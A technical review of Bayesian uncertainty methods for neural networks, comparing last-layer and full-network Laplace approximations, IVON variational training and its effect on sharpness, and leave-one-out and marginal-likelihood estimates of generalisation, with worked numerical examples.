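k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

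J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the chosen weights. If these are the last layer's weights, the derivatives are the features, so k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), which is called the conjugate kernel. If they are all the weights, k is the neural tangent kernel, which equals the conjugate kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers. In the three-weight network, the conjugate kernel is x₁x₁′ and the neural tangent kernel is 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. A different prior precision can compensate for the factor of two, but the conjugate kernel has no x₂x₂′ term.

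They score each kernel by its Bayes free energy, which is minus the log of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. For n training examples it is

F = ½ δ rᵀ(K + δτI)⁻¹r + ½ log det(K + δτI) − (n/2) log(δ/2π)

K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, τ is the noise variance, and r is the difference between the labels and the prior mean. The first term measures how badly the kernel fits the labels, and the second penalises a kernel that spreads probability over many possible sets of labels.

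They justify using free energy by arguing that a kernel that makes the training data probable should also produce a more faithful spread of functions after training. The argument is indirect because the free energy F depends only on the training examples. In the three-weight network, x₂ is zero for every training example, so the x₂x₂′ term contributes nothing to F. F is therefore the same with or without this term, even though the term alone changes the variance from 0.010 to 25.

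### Theory for random networks

The theory concerns networks with random, untrained weights. The number of examples and the width of every layer grow together at a fixed ratio, and the labels are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to the inputs. No model can therefore have a free energy below the entropy of the labels, which is (1 + ln 2π)/2, or about 1.42 nats per example.

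When the network is much wider than the number of examples, both kernels reach this minimum with a suitable prior precision, provided that the noise variance is below 1. The two differ when there are far more examples than features. The free energy per example for the last layer then approaches

½ (1/τ + ln τ + ln 2π)

With a noise variance of 0.1 this is 4.8 nats, and with 0.01 it is 48.6. The prior precision does not appear in the formula, so tuning it can't help. For the full network the formula is the same except that τ + c/δ replaces τ, where c is a positive constant that depends on the activation function and the depth. Choosing δ = c/(1 − τ) makes τ + c/δ equal to 1 and reduces the free energy to its minimum.

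The theory favours the full network only in this regime, which is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 final features and is trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, or 625 per feature.

The formula also explains the full network's advantage. A few features can't fit a huge number of unrelated labels, so the last-layer model has to attribute the labels to noise, and it is penalized heavily if the noise level τ is too small. The earlier layers add c/δ, which acts exactly like more noise. Setting τ to 1, the true variance of the labels, would bring the last-layer model to the same minimum. In this regime, the full network is therefore compensating for a noise level that is too low rather than capturing uncertainty about useful features.

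### Free energy during training

Wilson and colleagues also computed the free energy of both kernels while training small networks on artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a group of standard regression datasets. The free energy fell for both kernels, and the conjugate kernel's ended lower, even where it had started much higher. They take this as evidence that the full network has an advantage only at initialisation.

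However, the final ranking is partly built into the calculation. The prior mean is the trained network's predictions, so r approaches zero as the network fits its labels, and the ranking then depends only on the log-determinant. In most of these runs both kernels had the same δ and τ, and adding the earlier layers' contribution to K can't lower the determinant. In those runs, the last layer must therefore match or beat the full network once the fit is good enough, whatever features the network has learned.

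In these runs, the log-determinant hardly changed during training, so almost all of the fall in free energy came from the fit to the labels. The fit also improved during training with the prior mean set to zero, which removes the network's predictions from r. This suggests that the kernels themselves came to match the labels better, as one would expect if the features were becoming more useful.

Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the initialisation theory extends to one kind of trained network. When a two-layer network is trained by gradient descent with small enough steps, on labels produced by another network, the eigenvalues of both kernels stay the same in the limit of large width. The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

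### Experiments on trained networks

For the experiments, Wilson and colleagues sampled from both linear models without computing a Hessian. They trained each linear model from several random starting points around the trained weights, to match the labels or, in classification, the network's own outputs. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that affect the outputs on the training data. The weights keep their random starting values along the other directions, and the spread of the resulting models gives the epistemic uncertainty.

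This differs from standard last-layer Laplace in two ways. It assumes no noise, so any direction the data determine has no variance. In classification, it also uses squared error on the outputs, so the curvature does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. In the last-layer version, there are usually more training examples than final features, so full convergence could bring every run to the same weights and leave no spread. In practice, the features vary so little along many directions that gradient descent barely moves the weights along them before it stops, so the estimate depends partly on when training stops.

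The last-layer version had a lower NLL than the full-network version on seven of nine regression datasets, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest difference was on the Song dataset, where the NLL was 0.40 for the last layer and 0.65 for the full network. The full network had a slightly lower NLL on Protein (0.21 against 0.25) and Wine (0.28 against 0.31).

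In the image experiments, Wilson and colleagues used ResNet classifiers on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured uncertainty with either the variance of the predicted probabilities or epistemic uncertainty from the entropy formula, both of which measure the disagreement between samples. They scored these estimates by AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors and from unfamiliar images. Neither version of the linear model was consistently better.

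For language, they fine-tuned a classification head on GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

| Weights in the linear model | AUROC for errors | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71.2 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21.0 GB |

The last layer took about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory that the full network did. The difference in AUROC is within the variation between runs, but five runs are too few to rule out an advantage of a few hundredths for the full network.

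These results support using the last layer in place of the full linear approximation on ordinary prediction tasks, but they don't establish that the features are certain. Deep ensembles, whose members each learn their own features, performed best in the image comparison, which omitted them on ImageNet because of the computation required. A plausible reason is that they capture uncertainty about the features that both linear models miss.

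### Contrary evidence from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image or a time series by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step a network called the denoiser estimates the noise. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, argue that last-layer Laplace misses uncertainty that arises in the denoiser's earlier layers. They hold the random noise fixed, so that only the weights vary, and update the covariance V of the partly denoised sample at each step:

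V ← a²V + b² J Σ Jᵀ

Σ is the covariance of the weights, J contains the derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to the weights, and a and b are known constants for each step. Their method, FLARE, uses randomly selected weights from all layers. They compared it with the same calculation using only the last layer's weights, and with BayesDiff, an earlier method that uses last-layer Laplace but mixes weight uncertainty with the random noise of the generation process.

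The test used small models trained on three kinds of artificial time series. For each method, the researchers kept the generated series with the lowest uncertainty, usually half of them, and trained a classifier to distinguish these from the training data. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 50%. The table shows how much of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 50% this filtering closed, so a fall from 70% to 60% counts as 50%.

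| Time series | BayesDiff | Last layer | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves of either sign | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Waves of rising frequency | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Decaying waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

(The paper's text gives 76% instead of 85% for the last result.) The last layer did worse than FLARE every time, but its filtering hurt on only one dataset. It clearly helped on the other two, although Gupta and colleagues describe its gains as often negative or marginal. The rising-frequency result shows that the last layer's problem was not a lack of weights, because FLARE gave a more useful estimate there with 4,412 weights spread across the network than the last layer did with 10,320.

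Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They prove that FLARE's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of selected weights. They note that the last layer has no such guarantee, but this doesn't show that its estimates are poor. The proof also requires the network to have more weights than there are output values in the training data. The sine-wave data contain 50,000 output values (5,000 series of 10), and the model has fewer than 10,000 weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

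Estimating uncertainty from the last layer has given useful results on much larger diffusion models. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) fitted a diagonal Gaussian to the last-layer weights of models trained on ImageNet. They drew five sets of weights from it and generated an image with each, starting from the same noise. CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder, converted each image into a list of features, and the spread of these features across the five images gave the uncertainty. They then generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty.

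They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better sets. On a model called UViT, random selection scored 9.46, BayesDiff 9.16 and their method 7.89. The share of generated images that resembled real ones rose from 60.9% with random selection to 64.1% with their method. The share of real images covered by the generated set, which measures diversity, fell slightly from 73.8% to 71.9%. Using five samples takes 250 runs of the denoiser on top of the 50 for the image. On another model, a single sample with 25 steps kept most of the benefit, with an FID of 10.36 against 11.31 for random selection.

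BayesDiff used almost the same last-layer Gaussian but measured differences between pixels, and it barely improved on random selection. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their own uncertainty from pixels, it too became overly sensitive to image backgrounds. A last-layer method can therefore perform poorly because of how it measures disagreement. This does not explain Gupta and colleagues' result, because FLARE and their last-layer version used the same measure.

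### Whether the studies conflict

Wilson and colleagues compare the last layer with all layers, mostly in networks that predict labels. Gupta and colleagues compare the last layer with a random selection from all layers in small generative models. Jazbec and colleagues show that a last-layer estimate can be useful, but they have no full-network estimate to compare it with, so we can't tell from their results what the earlier layers would have added.

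The two diffusion studies also propagate uncertainty differently. Jazbec and colleagues repeat the whole generation with each set of weights, so a change in the final layer at one step affects the input to the entire network at every later step. Gupta and colleagues' formula only multiplies the variance from earlier steps by a² and leaves out the denoiser's response to a changed input. This omission may make the last layer look less informative than it would in a full simulation.

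The ratio of data to features also does not determine whether the last layer is enough. The sine-wave model has 32 final features for 5,000 training series, a high ratio at which the theory favours the full network. ResNet-50 on ImageNet has an even higher ratio, yet its last layer did about as well as the full network. The evidence supports using the last layer to find a classifier's errors, but someone working with a different kind of model should test the last layer against at least a random selection of weights from all layers.

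### What a last-layer estimate can show during training

Fitting last-layer Laplace at each checkpoint shows how well the training data determine the last-layer weights, given the features at that checkpoint. Feature learning affects the estimate only through the features' current values. Suppose 100 training examples all have last-layer features (1, 0), and early in training the network maps a test input to features (0, 1). With a noise variance and prior precision of 1, the variance of the network's output for the test input is 1. If the network later maps the same input to (1, 0), the variance falls to about 0.01.

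The Gaussian over the final weights is identical at both checkpoints, so the hundredfold fall in variance comes entirely from the features of the test input, which now match those of the training examples. This is a real change in the network, and it could accompany the discovery of a general rule. But the variance would fall by just as much if the network had wrongly grouped the input with the training examples. The last-layer estimate can't distinguish these two cases, though test accuracy can. The estimate also excludes uncertainty about whether the earlier layers have found the right features.

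A full linear approximation also accounts for small changes to the earlier weights, but it too describes only networks close to the current checkpoint. It would not represent very different features that the network might learn thousands of steps later.

The theory covers random networks at initialisation, plus the special case in which training leaves the kernels' eigenvalues unchanged. The experiments on errors, unfamiliar images and generated samples all use fully trained networks. The only evidence from during training is Wilson and colleagues' free-energy curves for small networks. These show that the ranking of the two kernels can reverse during a run, but they don't measure uncertainty on test inputs. We therefore don't know whether last-layer and full-network estimates would rise and fall together, for example around the late jump in test accuracy seen in delayed generalisation.

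Experimenters can check this for a particular run by computing both estimates at a few checkpoints. At the GPT-2 times above, 20 checkpoints would take 51 GPU-hours for the full network and about 5 for the last layer. A small transformer would need much less. The full-network estimate will be higher whenever both use the same prior precision, so it is more useful to compare how the estimates change across checkpoints and which inputs each ranks as most uncertain.

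## How the variance affects the training run it measures

Fitting a last-layer Laplace approximation at a checkpoint doesn't change the weights, so the run continues as it would have without the measurement. IVON computes every gradient at randomly displaced weights, and its current variance sets the size of the displacement. Two IVON runs with different variances can therefore produce different networks, so their uncertainty trajectories can differ because the networks differ as well as because the Gaussians have different widths.

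The same problem affects comparisons between the two methods. Qchohi and Rossi used separately trained transformers for IVON and last-layer Laplace. On their hardest test, which combines unseen tasks with unseen inputs, the Laplace networks generalised under a wider range of conditions. The IVON networks did comparably well only with the largest shares of training data. Differences between the two methods' uncertainty estimates in that study could therefore come partly from differences between the networks.

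### Training on a blurred loss

IVON minimises the average loss over its Gaussian, and this average can have its minimum at different weights from the original loss. The toy network from the first section, with output w² and a target of 1, fits perfectly at w = 1, where the curvature is 4. If we fix the standard deviation σ and ignore the prior, the averaged loss has its minimum at a mean of √(1 − 3σ²). With σ = 0.3, the mean is 0.85, where the original loss has a curvature of 2.4. With σ above 0.58, the mean goes to zero, and the network at the mean outputs 0 instead of 1. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) works through the same example with a loss twice as large.

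In classification, the averaging also acts like changing the training labels. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for logistic regression with a fixed Gaussian. Let p be the probability of "yes" at the mean weights, and let p̄ be the average probability of "yes" over the Gaussian. The averaged gradient equals the gradient at the mean weights with the label y replaced by y + p − p̄.

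Suppose the logit has a variance of 1 and the label is "yes", or 1. If the network wrongly gives a mean logit of −2, then p is 0.12 and p̄ is 0.16, so the label is effectively 0.96 and the example has less influence on the weights. At a mean logit of 2, the label is effectively 1.04 and the example has more influence. At a mean logit of 5, the label changes by only 0.004.

The result is approximate for deep networks. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with IVON, the change was largest for oddly shaped digits. On data with one kind of deliberately added labelling error, IVON was up to 9% more accurate than standard label smoothing, which alters every label by the same amount. The variance can therefore affect how strongly a network fits unusual examples, as well as how uncertain it appears about them.

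### The edge of stability

The variance also affects how sharp a region training can settle in. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. On a parabola with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the signed distance to the minimum by 1 − αc. With α = 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum at every step but still gets closer. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1 and the weight moves further away, so gradient descent converges only when the curvature is below 2/α, which is 20 here.

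The curvature of the loss changes as the network's weights move. When each step uses all the training data, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/α, where α is the learning rate. It then hovers there while the loss keeps falling, but unevenly. Cohen and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and named it the edge of stability.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) builds on a 2023 explanation by Damian and colleagues. Once sharpness passes 2/α, the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow. The third derivatives of the loss then push the weights towards lower sharpness, with a force proportional to the square of the swing. The swings shrink, and sharpness starts to rise again.

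Random minibatches keep sharpness below 2/α because they add to the swings. Liao and colleagues derive the size of the gap as

gap ≈ αbs² / (4r)

where s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, b is the strength of the stabilising force and r measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness. Halving the batch size roughly doubles s², so it also doubles the gap if nothing else changes. Their measurements on several kinds of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and learning rates, agreed with the formula.

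The learning rate can therefore affect a Laplace estimate even though the estimate doesn't affect training. For a network trained on 50,000 examples with α = 0.1 and a sharpness of 20, the total loss has a curvature of one million in the sharpest direction, so a Laplace approximation over all the weights has a standard deviation of about 0.001 there. With α = 0.2, the sharpness would hover near 10 and the variance in that direction would double. Lowering the learning rate partway through a run raises the limit on sharpness, so the Gaussian can then become narrower. The last layer's curvature can't exceed the sharpness of the whole network but may be far below it, so the effect on last-layer Laplace is harder to predict.

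### A lower threshold with weight noise

Ghosh and colleagues extended this analysis to training with weight noise. In their basic setting, the Gaussian has a fixed width and only its mean moves. Each step averages the gradients at S sampled weight settings. On a parabola, if g is the gradient at the mean, the expected change in the loss after one step is

−αg² + ½α²cg² + ½α²c³σ²/S

The first term is the progress made by moving downhill and the second is the cost of overshooting. The third comes from the weight noise, which changes the gradient by about cσ in a typical sample. Writing z for Sg²/σ², the loss falls on average if

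c + c³/z < 2/α

Solving for c gives the theorem's threshold:

c < (2/α) × VF(z), with VF(z) = α √(z/3) sinh( ⅓ arcsinh( (3/α) √(3/z) ) )

The variational factor, VF, is always below 1. For α = 0.1 and z = 1,000, the term outside the sinh is 1.826 and the sinh is 0.437. Their product is 0.80, which lowers the threshold from 20 to about 16. Doubling σ divides z by four and lowers the threshold from about 16 to 12.4. Halving σ instead, or averaging four samples rather than one, raises it from about 16 to 18.4.

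With many weights, the expected loss is certain to fall if the curvature in every direction is below that direction's threshold. It can still fall if the curvature is above the threshold in some directions, as long as the other directions lower the loss by more than these raise it. The threshold changes during training because z contains the squared gradient. Near a minimum, the gradient is tiny and the threshold approaches zero, because a noisy step there is more likely to raise the loss than to lower it.

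Training can exceed this threshold without diverging. On a parabola, the weight noise adds a random push of constant average size, so for any curvature below 2/α the mean eventually moves randomly within a limited range around the minimum. The parabola therefore can't explain why a network would move to a flatter region, but the third-derivative force probably can, since weight noise enlarges the same swings as minibatch noise.

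### Tests on neural networks

Ghosh and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network), a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using all the training data at every step. In all three, adding Gaussian noise to the weights gave lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent. They found the same on two other image datasets. For the perceptron, they also varied the noise at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Sharpness was lower with higher variance and with fewer samples, although some of the noisiest runs diverged.

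In the perceptron and the ResNet, sharpness also followed the threshold closely throughout training, but much of this agreement may be automatic, because the formula uses the gradient measured in the same run. On a parabola with α = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and one sample per step, the squared gradient at the mean eventually averages 1 if the curvature is 10, and 10.24 if the curvature is 16. With these averages, the formula gives thresholds of 10 and 16. It thus returns the curvature of any parabola on which the run has settled. For the perceptron, each of the leading eigenvalues stayed near its own threshold, as would also be expected if the agreement were automatic. The comparisons between runs with different noise levels are better evidence for the formula, because more noise led to lower sharpness.

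IVON differs from this setting because it learns its variances and divides each weight's gradient by h + δ. The relevant quantity for such optimisers is preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same division. It hovers near 2/α with Adam. Ghosh and colleagues found that it stayed lower with IVON, and that wider Gaussians lowered it further. The results were similar for all three architectures. Ghosh and colleagues did not derive a threshold for IVON, because its mean and variance change together, so there is no formula for the size of the effect.

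A learned variance can also reinforce itself. A wide Gaussian steers training towards flatter regions, where IVON measures less curvature and so keeps the Gaussian wide. This feedback is slow because h averages curvature estimates over many steps.

### What happens without a prior

Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, study a method that learns both the mean and the covariance but leaves out the divergence from the prior. Without that term, nothing in the objective rewards a wide Gaussian, so the noise could disappear during training and take its effect on sharpness with it. Their threshold is

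(2/α) / (1 + 1/(Sγ))

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one sample. For a single weight on a parabola, γ is g²/(c²σ²), and the condition is identical to the one that Ghosh and colleagues derived. The papers differ for larger models, where Marusic and colleagues use one ratio for the whole gradient instead of a separate threshold for each direction. If γ is 1, which they derive for linear regression under special assumptions, one sample per step halves the threshold and 16 samples lower it by only 6%.

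They tested this on pretrained 34-layer ResNets, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a distribution over only the first and last layers. Sharpness was lower than in standard training, but by less than half. They suggest that the noise was weak relative to the gradient because most layers had none. In runs with 1 to 16 samples, using fewer samples gave lower sharpness and better accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted test images. Sharpness varied with the number of samples as the formula predicted, but they chose γ to fit that curve, so the match supports the formula's shape but not its absolute values.

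They also argue that fixed noise can harm accuracy on ordinary test data, which is a reason to learn the noise. But the fixed-noise runs of Ghosh and colleagues had better test accuracy than gradient descent, so the harm probably depends on the amount of noise. Neither paper shows that lower sharpness caused the better accuracy, since the noise also changes the loss that training minimises.

In a smaller experiment, Marusic and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on three data points, with a Gaussian over the output-layer weights, and recorded the Gaussian's variance every 100 passes. The variance of the predictions on the training inputs fell by several orders of magnitude, while the total variance of the weights stayed close to its starting value. The Gaussian had narrowed only in the few directions that the training data determine.

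The timing of this fall depended on the number of samples per step, a setting often chosen to save computation. With four or more samples, the variance fell shortly after the learning rate reached its full value. With two, it fell noticeably later, and with one, it was still falling at the end of the run. The data, architecture and learning-rate schedule were the same in each case.

### When the starting variance is too large

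The starting variance also helps explain why ResNet-20's scores on CIFAR-10 depended so much on h₀. The table adds the starting standard deviation σ, calculated from Shen and colleagues' usual settings for this dataset, and two values of h₀ at which training partly failed.

| h₀ | Starting σ | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 44.0% | 0.050 |
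| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.033 |

With the smallest h₀, the noise prevented the network from learning, as in the toy example with a large σ. Near the point where training fails, the random seed can determine whether a network learns at all. At h₀ = 0.002, accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.07 at h₀ = 0.5.

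At h₀ = 0.01 the network learned, but it was 6 points less accurate than at 0.5. Its calibration error was also about 15 times as high, probably because averaging over such a wide Gaussian made the predictions underconfident. At h₀ = 5 the noise was so small that the calibration error approached SGD's 0.040, which suggests that the network was overconfident instead. Accuracy was almost the same at 0.5 and 5, so comparing accuracy alone would miss the fivefold difference in calibration error.

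The starting value can also affect step length. IVON multiplies the gradient by α/(h + δ), which equals αλσ², so steps are longer when the Gaussian is wider. Optionally rescaling the learning rate by h₀ + δ removes this effect at the start of training, but step lengths still change later as h changes.

### Comparing two trajectories

To compare the uncertainty trajectories of two IVON runs, experimenters need to use the same λ, h₀, β₂, weight decay and number of weight samples per training step in both. They also need to match the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and any rescaling or clipping of the steps, because these influence the curvature of the region that training reaches. They need several seeds per setting to see how much trajectories vary by chance.

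Two runs that start with the same σ can show different changes in σ even when the true curvature is the same. With no weight decay, Chen's starting σ of 0.01 (from h₀ = 0.001 and λ = 10 million) could also come from h₀ = 1 and λ = 10,000. If the true curvature is 0.1 and β₂ is 0.99999 in both runs, then after 1,000 steps σ has fallen by 29% in the run with h₀ = 0.001 and risen by 0.4% in the run with h₀ = 1.

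λ normally equals the number of training examples, so a run with more data has a smaller σ, which changes both the training noise and the measured uncertainty. Using the same λ for all runs avoids this, but the objective is then the standard Bayesian one for at most one dataset size.

Experimenters can partly correct for this by saving the means at each checkpoint and measuring the uncertainty of both runs again with the same σ for every weight. If the difference between the trajectories disappears, it came from the widths of the Gaussians. If it remains, the means differ, but the training noise may have caused that difference. To rule this out, they can train both networks with an ordinary optimiser under matched settings and fit the Gaussians only to the saved checkpoints.

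## Predicting test loss from training data

An uncertainty trajectory is more useful if it predicts something measurable, such as the loss on new examples. Held-out data measure that loss directly, but sometimes there are too few labelled examples to set any aside. A Gaussian over the weights gives two ways to estimate generalisation from the training set alone. One is the leave-one-out loss, the loss the model would have on each training example if it had been trained without that example. The other is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior.

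### Leaving out one example without retraining

Computing the exact leave-one-out loss requires one training run per example, or 50,000 runs for CIFAR-10. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives an estimate that needs no retraining.

The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by one likelihood factor per training example, so dividing by an example's factor removes that example. For linear regression this gives the exact change in the weights, a result that dates from the 1970s. For a neural network, Nickl and colleagues approximate each factor by a Gaussian at the current weights. With a few further simplifications, removing example i moves the mean m to about

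m + Σgᵢ

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. This is a training step in reverse. For the usual losses, gᵢ equals Jᵢᵀeᵢ, where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's output and eᵢ is the error, the predicted probability minus the label. To first order, the output fᵢ therefore shifts by JᵢΣJᵢᵀeᵢ. The part before the error is the variance of the output, vᵢ, so

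leave-one-out loss ≈ average of ℓ(fᵢ + vᵢeᵢ)

Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives a logit of 2 to an example labeled "yes" (1). The probability of "yes" is 0.881, the error is −0.119 and the loss is 0.127. A variance of 0.5 shifts the logit to 1.94 and raises the loss to 0.134, while a variance of 5 shifts the logit to 1.40 and raises the loss to about 0.220.

If the classifier had wrongly given a logit of −2, the error would be −0.881. A variance of 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.40, from 2.13 to 2.52, instead of 0.007. For small variances the increase is about vᵢeᵢ², so most of the estimated gap between training loss and test loss comes from examples the network still gets wrong.

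One simplification is to keep Σ the same after removing an example, although the Gaussian should widen when there are fewer data. This can make the estimated loss much too low for an example that the network has memorised. Take a logistic regression with one weight, a prior precision of 0.01 and a single training example with feature value 1 and label "yes". The MAP logit is 3.36 and the training loss is 0.034. Without the example, the logit would be 0 and the loss on it 0.693, but the estimate of that loss is only 0.074. Using the covariance computed without the example would give exactly 0.693 in this case.

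### Tests against held-out loss

Nickl and colleagues checked the estimates on finished networks by retraining without one example at a time. They did this for 1,000 examples each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing photographs) and for 100 from CIFAR-10. The estimated changes in the predictions correlated well with the true changes and roughly preserved the ranking of the examples. When they separately compared networks trained with different weight penalties, the leave-one-out estimate almost matched the test NLL. Both experiments used a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers, fitted after training.

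On FashionMNIST, an earlier version of IVON gave estimates that matched the test loss well throughout training. A diagonal Gauss-Newton approximation, fitted at checkpoints of an ordinary run, gave poor estimates. A Kronecker-factored approximation did better but was still less accurate than the IVON-type variances, even though it represents correlations between weights. All three networks had a test accuracy of about 91%, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On CIFAR-10, however, the accuracies were 81% for the IVON-type run and 74–75% for the other two, so the methods were predicting the losses of quite different networks.

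Shen and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. IVON's estimate closely followed the test loss over 100 passes through the data. A similar estimate with AdamW approached zero and reflected the training loss more than the test loss. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 75.0% and 74.7%, so a difference in generalisation does not explain this result. For an 18-layer and a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, IVON's estimates again followed the test loss more closely than those from AdamW or SGD.

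### How much comes from tuning h₀

IVON's variances vᵢ are inversely proportional to h + δ, where δ is the weight decay, so the starting value h₀ affects all of them. Shen and colleagues tried h₀ values of 0.008, 0.01 and 0.05 on ImageNet and chose 0.008 because it gave a faithful estimate of generalisation while keeping test accuracy competitive. Nickl and colleagues also chose h₀ from four values for good prediction. The estimate uses only training data, but checking whether it is faithful requires held-out data.

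The choice of h₀ strongly affects the estimated loss. Lowering h₀ from 0.05, which Shen and colleagues used for their main ImageNet results, to 0.008 multiplies the starting variances by about 6. In the example with a logit of 2, increasing the variance from 0.8 to 5 raises the estimated loss from 0.139 to 0.220.

The starting value, h₀, also decays slowly. The ImageNet run used β₂ = 0.999999. With batches of 1,024 images, for example, 100 passes through the data would take about 125,000 steps, and h would retain 88% of h₀ at the end.

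The comparison with AdamW also depends on scale. For AdamW, Shen and colleagues set each weight's variance to

1 / (N(√s + δ))

where N is the number of training examples and s is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. With AdamW's weight decay of 0.1 as δ, the variance can't exceed 10/N. IVON's variances start at about 124/N. AdamW's estimate may therefore have stayed near the training loss because its variances were too small overall, not because squared gradients are a poor guide to which weights are uncertain. For SGD, every variance was about 1/N, a tenth of IVON's starting value in the CIFAR-10 runs. Multiplying each method's variances by one tuned constant would give a fairer comparison.

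Tuning one constant can't account for all of the agreement, because it can match the test loss at one point but not along a whole curve. The errors and output derivatives also change during training, and IVON's estimate followed the test loss as they changed. The ImageNet result is good evidence that variance times error can track generalisation, but weaker evidence that IVON's learned variances are the reason it does. The CIFAR-10 runs are more informative about the learned variances because only 14% of h₀ remained at the end.

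### Sensitivity to individual examples

The product vᵢeᵢ also shows which examples the network depends on. Shen and colleagues call its absolute value the network's sensitivity to an example. This sensitivity is low for examples the network classifies correctly and confidently, and high when the error, the variance or both are large.

Shen and colleagues compared the sensitivities of ImageNet pictures labelled "great white shark" after 50 and 100 passes through the data. At both points, the low-sensitivity pictures were mostly typical photographs of sharks. The high-sensitivity pictures were unusual and possibly mislabelled or ambiguous. In one, a woman's face was more prominent than the shark. The set of high-sensitivity pictures changed between the two checkpoints, and the distribution of sensitivities became flatter. They suggest that the network may learn these pictures later in training.

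Nickl and colleagues found the opposite trend on FashionMNIST, where sensitivity became concentrated in a small fraction of the examples during training. The datasets, networks and measures of sensitivity all differed. Nickl and colleagues multiplied vᵢeᵢ by the slope of the function that turns outputs into probabilities, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no question. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the error is almost 1, but this slope is only about 0.01. A confidently misclassified example can therefore have a low sensitivity by their measure and a high one by the other.

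Sensitivity can also fall during training because of either a smaller error or a smaller variance, and recording the two separately would distinguish these cases. The retraining experiments validated individual sensitivities only for finished networks. The comparisons with test loss during training check only the combined effect of the sensitivities, so they can't show whether the ranking of examples at an early checkpoint is right.

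### Marginal likelihood as a score for models

The formula used earlier to tune the prior precision left out the fit to the data, which is the same for every prior. With that term included, the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood is

log p(D | ŵ) − ½[δ‖ŵ‖² + log det(H/δ + I)]

where δ is now the prior precision and H is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights ŵ. The first term measures how well the network fits the training data. The rest penalises large weights and high curvature. A direction with a curvature of 99 and a prior precision of 1 contributes ½ ln 100, or 2.30 nats, to the penalty. That equals the log of the factor of 10 by which the data have shrunk the standard deviation. A direction with no curvature contributes nothing.

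The exact marginal likelihood also resembles a form of cross-validation, because its logarithm is a sum of predictions:

log p(D) = log p(D₁) + log p(D₂ | D₁) + log p(D₃ | D₁, D₂) + …

Each term of the log marginal likelihood scores the prediction of one example from the examples before it, while the leave-one-out loss scores the prediction of each example from all the others. The marginal likelihood therefore also includes predictions made from very few examples, which depend heavily on the prior.

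MacKay used this estimate to choose between small networks and to set their prior precision. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for larger networks. This version, which later papers call online Laplace, alternates ordinary training with updates to settings such as the prior precision. In their main image experiments, Immer and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data. Every ten passes, they recomputed the curvature, then took 100 gradient steps on the settings to increase the estimated marginal likelihood. Each layer had its own prior precision. After training, they compared architectures by their final estimated marginal likelihoods.

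The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a plain convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet. The baseline used settings chosen on validation data for the CNN and settings from earlier work for the ResNet. The last column is the negative log marginal likelihood per training example, so lower is better.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Test NLL | Marginal likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
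| CNN | Baseline | 77.4% | 0.680 | – |
| CNN | Online Laplace, Kronecker | 80.5% | 0.644 | 0.967 |
| CNN | Online Laplace, diagonal | 80.2% | 0.600 | 1.359 |
| ResNet | Baseline | 83.7% | 1.060 | – |
| ResNet | Online Laplace, Kronecker | 86.1% | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ResNet | Online Laplace, diagonal | 85.8% | 0.464 | 0.876 |

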